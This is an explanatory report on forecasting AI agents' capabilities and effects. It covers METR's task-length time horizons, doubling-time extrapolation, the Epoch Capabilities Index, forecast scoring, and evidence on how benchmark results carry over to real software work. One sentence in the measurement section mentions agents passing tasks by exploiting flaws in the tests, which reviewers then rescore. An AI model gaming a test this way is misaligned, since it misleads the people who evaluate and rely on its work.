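# Forecasting AI agents: what they will be able to do, and their effects on people, organisations and society

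## What a forecast about AI agents must specify

An AI agent is an AI model set up to pursue a goal over many steps, using tools and acting on the results. Developers have built agents for software engineering, research, customer service and robot control. The market is young, and 24 of the 30 widely used agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) came out or gained major agentic features in 2024 or 2025. Forecasting AI agents means estimating what they will be able to do and how they will affect the people who work with them, organisations and society. Published estimates differ widely. Forecasters disagree about the technology, but a good part of the difference arises because they use the same words for different events. A forecaster therefore has to specify the event before anyone can check the forecast or compare it with another.

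### What an agent is

An agent uses the same kind of model as a chatbot, but with different software around it, which developers call scaffolding. Scaffolding gives the model tools such as a memory, a web browser and control of a computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that these tools let it plan, act and pursue a goal with much less human oversight. If a program crashes, a chatbot will suggest a repair, while a coding agent will open the files, change them, run the program, read the new error message and try again. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) points out a greater contrast in finance, where a language model can describe an investment strategy while an agent can place the trades.

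There is no agreed boundary between the two. Staufer and colleagues decline to offer a definition, but they required four properties for inclusion in their catalogue. A product had to work with little oversight, pursue a broad goal by breaking it into smaller ones, change something in its environment instead of only conversing, and cope with loosely worded or unfamiliar tasks. In practice, this meant at least three tool calls without help and permission to write to a computer. A different threshold would admit different products, so a prediction that half of all firms will use agents by 2028 means little until the forecaster says what counts as an agent.

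In December 2026 the best agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, inside the company, they complete unaided 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that their success rate ranges from 79% on checking training runs to 25% on complex code for running finished models. They are weaker where success depends on judgement. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had models design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

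### From capability to effect

Five links connect an agent's test score to anything a worker or a government minister would notice. The first is capability, meaning what an agent can do under test conditions. The second is reliability in real conditions, where instructions are incomplete and mistakes cost money. The third is adoption, the share of people or firms that use AI, or of tasks it is used for. The fourth is any change in how people do the work, since adoption may leave it much as it was. The fifth is the effect on wages, output, employment or whatever else the forecaster cares about.

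*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, uses a coarser version of this chain. It separates the first existence of a capability from its deployment in widely used products, and both from the onset of measurable change in society. The review is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it mostly means AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. It argues that a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right, because one is predicting a capability and the other an effect. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave 2047 as their median year for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour, which also requires economic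 deployment. Some of that gap may not reflect a considered view about deployment, because the review also reports that question wording has large effects on the answers.

Each link can cause delays. METR expresses capability as a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which it predicts that an agent will succeed with a stated probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives three reasons why an eight-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can do a day of anybody's job: the human times are closer to those of a newcomer than of an employee who knows the project, the tasks come mainly from software and related fields, and most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. The commentator Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that, at 80% success, horizons estimated from benchmark scores are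 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observes in its internal work. The two sets of tasks differ, so the ratio cannot be used to convert one horizon into the other, but it suggests how large the gap between the first link and the second can be.

Delays later in the chain can be much longer. Productivity across American manufacturing rose two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues compare these cases to warn against relying too heavily on history. But the cases concern different links in the chain, since the ChatGPT figure measures adoption and the factory delay came after adoption had begun. A single technology could easily spread within months and still take decades to raise productivity.

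A forecaster can estimate the probability of the whole chain by multiplying the probabilities of its steps, provided that each probability assumes all the earlier steps have happened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability is 0.9 that agents will pass some demanding programming test by 2028, 0.7 that they will then be reliable inside firms, 0.6 that most firms will then adopt them, 0.5 that those firms will reorganise their work around them, and 0.5 that employment will then fall measurably. Each step is at least as likely as not, but the probability of all five is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.09. This figure covers only one path to lower employment. Employers might stop hiring because they expect good agents, before any exist, and Sarma and colleagues allow that sufficiently capable AI could speed up its own deployment.

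### A programmer, her firm and her profession

Effects also differ by scale, and the example of a programmer who starts to use a coding agent can illustrate each one. In tests, the agent finishes tasks that would take her five hours. It fails more often on her firm's code, which has unwritten conventions, and she has to check its work. She gives it some tasks and keeps others. She spends less of her day writing code and more of it describing what she wants and reviewing the results. The effect on her might be more finished work, a shorter day, a higher wage or a duller job, and a forecaster has to say which.

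For her firm, the quantities that matter are output, costs and headcount, which depend on decisions she does not make. If every release has to wait for one security reviewer, writing twice as much code lengthens the queue without getting the product out sooner. If the firm hires a second reviewer or changes what needs review, the programmer's same gain may lead to faster releases.

A forecast of programmers' employment must also account for how firms and customers respond to agents. Suppose that agents raise each programmer's output by half. Firms would then need only two-thirds as many programmers to produce the same amount of software. But software would also become cheaper to make, and customers might buy more of it. If they buy half as much again, employment stays the same, and if they buy twice as much, firms need a third more programmers than at the start. The same gain in productivity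 could therefore shrink the profession, enlarge it or leave its size unchanged. Observing one programmer would not show which will happen, because that depends on the demand for software.

### Making a vague question forecastable

The question "Will agents transform work?" doesn't specify a date, a scale, or which link in the chain from agents' capabilities to their effects it concerns. Two people could confidently give opposite answers and never find out who was right. A usable forecast must specify a quantity, a date, a source that will settle the answer, and the conditions under which the forecast holds.

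At the scale of the labour market, the result might be the number of people working as software developers in the United States in 2028, as a percentage of the number in 2026, based on annual averages from the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official unemployment rate. The question has to name the occupations it includes, because the official classification lists computer programmers separately from software developers, and one group could shrink while the other grew. For the firm, the result might be the median number of days from a customer's request to its release, according to the firm's own records for the last quarter of 2027. For the programmer, it might be her hours per completed task.

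Conditions matter most to people who have to act on the forecast. Sarma and colleagues observe that a decision-maker who knows only that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening learns little about whether a given action would change it. They recommend conditional questions, such as how capabilities will develop under different levels of investment. The forecast about developers could be conditional on Congress passing no law before 2028 that restricts the use of agents. If Congress did pass one, nobody would score the forecast. A conditional forecast is still not a claim that the condition causes the outcome. Someone might expect fewer developers if firms adopt agents rapidly, because a recession would push firms both to buy agents and to cut staff. That forecast could prove accurate even if nobody lost a job because of agents.

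Making a forecasting question precise can leave out part of what people want to know. Platforms that host public forecasting questions need criteria that anyone can verify. Sarma and colleagues argue that, for AGI, this requirement narrows the target and so probably makes the predicted dates earlier. The number of software developers is likewise a poor measure of the transformation of work. For someone interested in the broad question, it is better to ask several narrow questions, at different links and scales, than one question that tries to cover everything.

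### Medians, intervals and scores

A single number doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. Forecasters predicting a quantity therefore usually give a median, which the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below, and an interval with the probability that the outcome lies inside it. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) looks back on a forecast of this form. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted what the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, her 20th percentile about 15 hours and her 80th about 40 hours. She therefore gave a 60% chance that the answer would lie between about 15 and 40 hours, a 20% chance that it would be lower and a 20% chance that it would be higher.

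Seven weeks later she thought the forecast much too low. The leading model in January had a horizon of about five hours, one released in February measured about 12, and her new guess for the end of the year was over 100. She had specified the quantity and the date well enough, but the source was weak. METR's tests contained so few long tasks that the 95% confidence interval for the February model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and since May METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. Cotra's median and nearly all of her interval were above the range that the tests could measure reliably. METR published its next update in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America reports that the update includes much longer tasks. These help with measurement, but it is still unclear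 whether a figure from new tasks should settle a forecast made when only the old ones existed. A careful question-writer decides in advance what happens if the source changes or stops.

One miss does not make a bad forecaster, since an interval with a 60% chance of containing the answer should miss two times in five. A forecaster is well calibrated if, over many forecasts, events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time and their 60% intervals contain about 60% of the outcomes. Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful, because a weather forecaster can achieve it by announcing the yearly average chance of rain every morning. Measuring calibration also requires many forecasts whose outcomes are known, and Sarma and colleagues find that forecasting of AGI lacks these.

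The Brier score rewards both calibration and informativeness. For a single event it is (p − outcome)², where p is the forecast probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25. Cotra's percentiles imply a probability of 0.2 that the horizon would exceed 40 hours. If it does, that forecast scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, while a rival forecast of 0.6 scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If it does not, Cotra's forecast scores 0.04 and the rival forecast scores 0.36.

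The score squares the error so that forecasters do best, on average, by stating the probability they believe. If an event's true probability is q, a forecaster who states p can expect a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster cannot change the second term, and the first is smallest when p equals q. With a true probability of 0.6, a forecast of 0.6 has an expected score of 0.24, while a forecast of 0.9 has a worse one of 0.33. Since q(1 − q) is large for events that are hard to predict, comparing two people's averages is fair only when they have answered the same questions.

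Forecasters use three broad kinds of method. In trend extrapolation, they fit a curve to past measurements and extend it. Cotra began this way, then raised the result to allow for a possible recent acceleration. In expert elicitation, researchers follow a fixed procedure to collect probabilities or other estimates from selected people. Scenarios are detailed descriptions of possible futures, which planners can use to explore consequences even when nobody can justify a probability.

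## Extrapolating the length of task that agents can complete

To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster needs several years of measurements on one scale. Few benchmarks provide them, because a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the best models often solve nearly all of the tasks soon after it appears. METR's time horizon covers models from 2019 onwards, and forecasters extrapolate it more than any other measure of what agents can do. The horizon is expressed in hours, but it is a statistical estimate rather than a direct measurement, and its uses and weaknesses depend on how METR calculates it.

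### Measuring a horizon

METR first times how long people take to complete self-contained tasks. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and asks them to work as quickly as they can. A program scores the results. The version of the test introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks. According to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, each task usually has about four human attempts.

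METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken by people who completed it successfully. If three people take one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long, because the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4 is two. One very slow person raises this average less than they would raise the arithmetic mean. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's estimate instead.

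A task also has to be a single coherent piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals another bug.

METR then runs the agent six times on each task, with limits on time and on the amount of text the model may process. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent got a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the test, and rescore them. This leaves a list of successes and failures, each with a human time attached. For each agent, METR fits the curve

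log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

where p is the probability of success and t is the human time in minutes. The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of success, and its natural logarithm is the log-odds. A more able agent has a higher α. The number β sets how fast success falls off, since each doubling of t lowers the log-odds by β. On a graph with the logarithm of time along the bottom, p falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 in an S-shape, which statisticians call a logistic curve.

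The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen probability. At 50% the odds are even and the log-odds are zero, so log₂ t = α/β and

H₅₀ = 2^(α/β).

At 80% the odds are 4 to 1, which gives H₈₀ = 2^((α − ln 4)/β), with ln 4 equal to about 1.39.

For OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays METR's original figures of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The first is 5.5 times the second, or 2.45 doublings. Over those doublings the log-odds fall by 1.39, so β is 1.39 / 2.45, or about 0.57, and α is about 4.0. With these values, the curve predicts success on 86% of attempts at 15-minute tasks and 26% at eight-hour tasks.

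METR (2026), in a January note on the limits of the time-horizon measure, warns that the 80% horizon is not an independent estimate. If an agent improves on long tasks that it rarely solves, the fitted curve flattens, and the agent's 80% horizon can fall even though it is no worse at short tasks.

### What a two-hour horizon means

The two hours are a human expert's working time. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks that they complete.

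An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds in about half of its attempts at two-hour tasks, but its chance of success varies widely from task to task. METR found that, of the tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance on each task, six attempts would have produced at least one success on 98% of them. Because it always failed on about a third, the actual figure can't be much above two-thirds. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole set of tasks. All of a model's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent. Knowing which kinds of task an agent fails on therefore allows much better predictions than the horizon alone, and giving the agent more attempts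 will help less than the 50% figure suggests.

The number also applies only to the kind of task METR tests. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with longer or shorter time horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

### From horizons to a doubling time

To get a trend, METR plots the horizons of record-setting models against their release dates and fits a straight line to the logarithms. A straight line on a logarithmic scale is exponential growth, which a forecaster can write as

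H(d) = H₀ × 2^(d/D),

where H₀ is the horizon at the start, d is the number of days since then and D is the doubling time. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, release dates play no part in estimating the individual horizons, so the method does not build exponential growth into the results. METR tried a straight line in hours and a hyperbola on models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. It does not use a curve that levels off, because it has seen no slowing, and small differences in early data would put the ceiling in wildly different places.

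The doubling time depends on which models the forecaster includes and which tasks those models attempted. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced the 228 tasks, compares them with the original 170:

| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

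The two figures in the first row agree partly because METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023. In the other rows, the new tasks made the trend steeper by lowering the estimates for old models and raising those for recent ones. The estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. GPT-5, which was METR's example of a two-hour model, rose by 55% to more than three and a half hours. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. Where the old and new results agree, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate experiments would be, because they share 155 tasks and 1,707 runs (*Within-task hazards of AI agents*, 2026).

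### A forecast for the end of 2026

In late November 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, whose time horizon METR measured at about five hours. The end of 2026 was then 400 days away. If the time horizon doubles every 196 days, it will double 400/196, or 2.04, times by then and reach 5 × 2^2.04, or about 21 hours. A doubling time of 131 days gives about 42 hours. A doubling time of 110 days, close to the one measured on the original tasks for models since 2024, gives about 62 hours, and 89 days gives about 113 hours.

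Measurement noise changes the forecast less than the choice of window does. METR's 95% interval for the 131-day doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days, which gives between 28 and 67 hours at the end of 2026. That is a factor of 2.4, compared with 5.5 for the choice of window. The starting point is also uncertain, since the interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, a factor of 4.3. But an error in the starting point changes the forecast by the same factor at every date, whereas an error in the doubling time compounds. By the end of 2027, the 196-day trend gives about 75 hours and the 89-day trend about 1,900.

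Ajeya Cotra's forecast of January 2026 shows how much the choice of period can matter. She started from the trend since 2019, which implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of 2026. Her median forecast was 24 hours, which means doubling every 177 days from Opus 4.5's five hours. Her 80th percentile was 40 hours, which means doubling every 133 days. Two weeks later, METR published a central estimate of 131 days for models since 2023, so the rate she had treated as a fairly unlikely high case was about what the trend over the shorter period implied.

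She revised her forecast to over 100 hours in March, after METR tested Claude Opus 4.6. Of the 19 software engineering tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Horizons would have to double about every three and a half months to get from that model's 12 hours in early February to 100 by the end of the year, so her revision combined a higher starting point with a growth rate close to that of the faster windows.

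*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which covers the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling about every 110 days. If a working week is 40 hours, the length doubled three times in the year after Opus 4.5. Forty hours is well above Cotra's January median and about equal to her 80th percentile, but far below what she expected in March. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed in between. Even so, extrapolating the trend since 2019 would have given too low a figure for 2026, while using the 131-day doubling time would have come close.

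### Choosing a window

A forecaster can test a window or a curve on past data by hiding the later data and checking how well the earlier data predict them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, did this with eight curves in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). The curves ranged from a constant rate of progress to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. The researchers fitted each curve to the data up to some point, measured its errors over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process.

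Epoch AI best predicted the logarithm of METR's horizon by fitting one straight line to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and another to all other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves predicted almost as well, however, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reached a similar result by fitting four curves to METR's data, which matched past results equally well but gave very different forecasts.

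More statistics will not settle whether the faster growth will continue, so forecasters have to ask what caused it and whether that cause will last. When reasoning models appeared, developers were also making heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. It works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Developers could expand this training quickly while it used a small part of their computing power, but once it uses a large part, each further expansion requires many more chips, and growth could slow to its earlier rate. However, AI may be speeding up AI research itself, which is a reason to expect that growth will not slow. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic grew about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the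 year before.

A trend fitted to a short window picks up a change like the arrival of reasoning models sooner, but it is based on fewer models, so two unusually good releases can make it much steeper. Choosing a window by its fit alone would not be safe.

### When agents outgrow the tasks

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it can no longer be used to tell them apart. Epoch AI explains that a very good model and an extremely good one both get 100%, so a benchmark is useful only for comparing models in the middle of its range. Saturation also makes time horizons hard to estimate. METR uses a mixture of successes and failures to find the task length at which an agent succeeds 50% of the time. If an agent solves most of the longest tasks, there are hardly any data for the task lengths at which its success rate falls.

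This explains why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is lopsided, running from 5.3 to 66 hours around an estimate of 12. METR had plenty of tasks that could show the model's true figure was above five hours, but few that could show it was below 60. Adding longer tasks helped with Opus 4.5, whose upper limit fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate when METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But people had been timed completing only five of those 31 tasks, and METR estimated the length of the others.

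Statistical modelling choices also matter more near saturation. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) describes correcting a mistake in regularisation, a technique that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. The correction lowered the estimated 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

#### Errors in the human times

The human times could be too short or too long. METR counts only successful attempts, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that this biases task lengths downward. But METR believes its times are probably too long for an expert who already knows the project.

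*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to see how much such errors matter. Allowing for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

Much of this stability follows from arithmetic. If every task takes k times as long as METR estimates, every horizon is also k times as long. On the logarithmic plot, the whole line moves up by log₂ k and its slope stays the same. The date at which agents reach a given horizon therefore moves by D × log₂ k, where D is the doubling time. With a doubling time of 131 days, a factor of 2.3 moves the date by 157 days, or about five months. That error is small for a forecast several years ahead but serious for one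 about next spring.

An error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would cause such an error. Ordinary professionals would then need proportionally more extra time on long tasks than on short ones. If their time rose as the 1.1th power of METR's figure, each doubling on METR's scale would be 1.1 doublings for them, and a doubling time of 131 days would really be 119 days.

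#### Does difficulty rise steadily with length?

METR assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for an AI model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption by replacing log₂ t in the formula with f(log₂ t), where f is a flexible curve that can bend but never fall, and estimated one f for all 26 models. The estimated f is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore took much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

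The flexible curves had better average scores than the straight line when predicting tasks left out of the fitting. They mainly changed the estimates for models of GPT-4's generation, which had horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the different methods gave almost the same results, so the reanalysis does not greatly change the estimate of the current horizon. But it raises a problem for extrapolation, because METR's tasks then went up to about 30 hours and nobody knows the shape of f beyond that. If difficulty hardly rises between a week and a month, a small improvement in models could increase the horizon several-fold. If it rises steeply, the horizon could stall while models go on improving as before.

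Nguyen and Fithian also estimated the models' abilities (α) directly and rescaled them to compare with METR's plot. The rescaled abilities matched METR's published time horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. METR's trend may therefore be better evidence of steady growth in ability than of growth in time horizons measured in hours.

*BRIDGE* (2026) estimates how long tasks take people without timing them on each one. It infers a task's difficulty from which models solve it, then converts that difficulty into human time using a relationship fitted to METR's data. The conversion assumes that difficulty is linear in the logarithm of human time, so it works only where that relationship holds.

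Agreement between benchmarks does not remove the doubt either. Nathan Witkin, who wrote the critique *Against the METR Graph*, argues in a discussion on Transformer that the benchmarks with similar trends share many of METR's problems. He says that many of the human completion times are guesses, the tasks are unrealistic in similar ways, and developers train their models to do well on all of these benchmarks.

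#### Very long tasks

The horizon's meaning is less clear for tasks that take weeks or months. Cotra observes that people nearly always divide a year-long software project among several workers, but can't usefully divide a one-hour debugging job. If long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work might make progress on projects of any size, with some agents planning and others carrying out the pieces. A forecast that agents can't handle a year-long project until the horizon has doubled several more times would then give too late a date.

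Cotra doubts that splitting up long projects will fully work, because doing it cleanly enough for a six-month project might itself take two months. A colleague of hers has proposed the calendar time that a large team would need as a better guide to difficulty. Work that people can easily divide among themselves would then no longer count as long.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, gets round the saturation of any single benchmark by merging many into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, set out the statistical framework. It belongs to item-response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different tests. In a common form of the theory, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

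p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The log-odds are then a(θ − b), a straight line in ability. METR's formula has the same structure, except that it uses human time to stand for difficulty.

Researchers can put two benchmarks on a common scale if they have tested enough models on both. For example, if some models score around 80% on an old benchmark and 10% on a new one, the difference shows how much harder the new one is. Researchers can then place a later model on the same scale even if it was tested only on the new benchmark, so the series can continue after the old benchmark saturates.

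The formula also shows why forecasters should not draw straight lines through percentage scores. If a model's log-odds rise by one unit at a time, its score goes from 5% to 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. A straight line through 50% and 73% would give 96% next and then 119%. It is better to convert the scores to log-odds, extend the line there and convert back.

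Some scores need adjusting first, because a model that guesses on a test with four choices gets about 25%, and flawed questions may keep even a perfect model below 100%. In one of its indices, Epoch AI uses (score − guessing rate) / (maximum − guessing rate). A score of 40% on the four-choice test, with a maximum of 100%, becomes 0.15/0.75, or 20%. Log-odds are still unreliable when a benchmark is saturated. On a test of 100 questions, going from 98 to 99 correct changes the log-odds about as much as going from 50 to 67, but a single badly written question could explain the difference between 98 and 99.

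The ECI has no natural unit, but for reference, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A September 2026 analysis by Epoch AI estimated that the best score had grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gives GPT-6 Astra 169 and Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174. Another year of growth at 14 points would take the record to 188. Since Epoch AI has published two figures for GPT-6 Astra, a forecast about the ECI should specify which edition will settle it.

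The ECI can grow steadily while the time horizon grows exponentially, because the logarithm of the horizon rises linearly with ability. If horizons double every 110 days, they double 3.3 times a year, and each doubling corresponds to roughly four points on the ECI. Forecasters use conversions like this to estimate horizons that METR has not measured. Naam's ratio of 33 between benchmark horizons and OpenAI's internal ones depends on such a conversion.

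A single index also hides differences between fields. On Epoch AI's separate scales, GPT-6 Astra scores 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. The software engineering scale is more relevant to a forecast about coding agents. A record score also does not guarantee competence in a job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither of the two models at the top of the ECI met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

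A more basic objection to any such scale is that a benchmark can show that one model is better than another without showing by how much. Any rescaling that keeps the models in the same order fits that ranking equally well, and it can turn steady progress into acceleration or slowdown. For example, if horizons in successive years are 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, growth is accelerating when measured in hours but constant when measured in doublings. Neither is the true rate of growth in capability, since nobody has an independent unit of capability to check it against. Trends on the log-odds scale have been fairly straight, which is a good reason to use it for prediction but doesn't prove that equal steps have equal practical importance.

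The objection barely affects forecasts of next year's ECI or METR's next measurement, because the scoring rule defines both. It matters when someone infers that agents will be twice as useful because their horizon has doubled. Going from four hours to eight might matter little to a programmer whose tasks all take less than two hours, but a lot to a firm that assigns work by the day.

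## Checking whether test results carry over to real work

METR's time horizon could keep doubling every few months while agents' usefulness at work grows more slowly, or grows just as fast from a much lower starting point. This could happen even if the measurements are correct. Test designers need tasks that people and models can attempt under identical conditions and that a program can score, and few jobs consist of such tasks. Since 2025, METR, OpenAI and Google have published evidence on how much the difference between test tasks and real work matters.

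### Clean tests and messy work

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, lists five differences between its tasks and real ones. A program scores every task, which leaves little room for judgement about what a good result would be. The agent does not have to cooperate or compete with other agents. It rarely has to economise on a scarce resource, and a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt. The files and programs it works on mostly change only when the agent changes them. A programmer updating a live payment system has few of these advantages, because a colleague may edit the same file and one bad release can lose customers.

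METR also rated its tasks for "messiness" using 16 factors of this kind. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and argues that METR should have made this its main result. Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the figure is weak evidence about today's agents. If the messier tasks were also longer, their length would explain part of the low success rate.

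Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, expects such complications to matter more as agents take on longer tasks. A project that lasts for weeks usually depends on other people's work, its goal may change along the way, and people may disagree about whether the result is good. Employers also struggle to judge human work of this kind, so there is no ready standard for judging an agent's.

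Task times in METR's tests also differ from task times at work. METR gave some problems from its own code both to hired programmers and to the staff who maintained that code, and the staff were 5 to 18 times faster. A task that takes a capable newcomer five hours might therefore take an insider between 17 minutes and an hour. This comes from a handful of problems, but it suggests that an agent's horizon would be much shorter than METR's figure if measured in employees' hours.

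### Review by software maintainers

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model gets a description of a problem and the code from before the fix, and succeeds if its change passes a set of tests it cannot see. In a real project, the change would also have to satisfy a maintainer, one of the people who decide what goes into the code.

METR (2026) had four maintainers from three of these projects review 296 changes written by AI, without telling them who or what wrote each one. The changes came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treated this as the practical maximum and divided the agents' acceptance rates by it, so a rate of 34% became 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still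 on average 24 percentage points below the automatic ones, compared with 35 points before it.

Maintainers rejected some changes because they did not solve the problem or broke other code, and others because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons changed as models improved. Claude Opus 4 got only a few more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its rejected changes failed only on code quality. Counting only accepted changes would miss most of that progress.

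The gap does not measure a fixed limit on what agents can do, because each agent had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally read the reviewer's comments and try again. But METR also told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made the review easier to pass than a real one.

METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and much smaller comparison, also estimated how much work remained. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the original developers' tests. METR's staff examined 15 of the changes and found none that a maintainer could merge as it stood. They estimated that the four that had passed the tests needed another 26 minutes of work each on average, whereas people had taken 1.3 hours to do the tasks from scratch. Code that fails review can therefore still save time, though the estimate leaves out the time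 a developer would need to find the problems.

Automatic scoring can also be too strict. OpenAI found that some tests in the original SWE-bench rejected correct fixes, for instance because they required one particular solution or failed on a different version of the programming language. It created SWE-bench Verified to remove such cases. METR's maintainers checked failed attempts at 27 problems and found one where the tests had rejected a valid fix, so in that sample the tests were far more often too generous than too strict.

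Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, has since built a benchmark around the maintainer's decision. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) reports that Cognition wrote the criteria with more than 20 maintainers, and that the best model in June scored 13.4% on the hardest subset. Cognition released a second version in October, and Anthropic's November announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 reports that the model scored 49.1% on it. The two scores can't be used to calculate a growth rate because they come from different versions, but a low acceptance score from mid-2026 is already a poor guide to how models perform at the end of the year.

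### Tasks that require judgement

A maintainer can at least compare a change with the problem it is meant to solve, but in research there is often no such defined problem to check a result against. In November 2026, METR added tasks whose results only a person could assess. In one, models had to design new evaluations, and none produced anything that METR's staff found useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that they did this worse than people.

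The models improved at designing evaluations. METR placed designs from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". None of the designs was useful to METR, so a design can evidently clear this bar without being good enough for a researcher to adopt. This is progress on work that no program can score, but two grades a year apart are too few to fit a curve. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

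If much of the recent growth in time horizons comes from reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, judgement could improve more slowly. METR chose its judgement tasks for their relevance to automating AI research, and they are a small sample even of the work in that field.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

The most direct evidence comes from companies that record what happens when employees give agents real work. At OpenAI, the share of two- to four-hour research tasks that agents completed unaided rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October.

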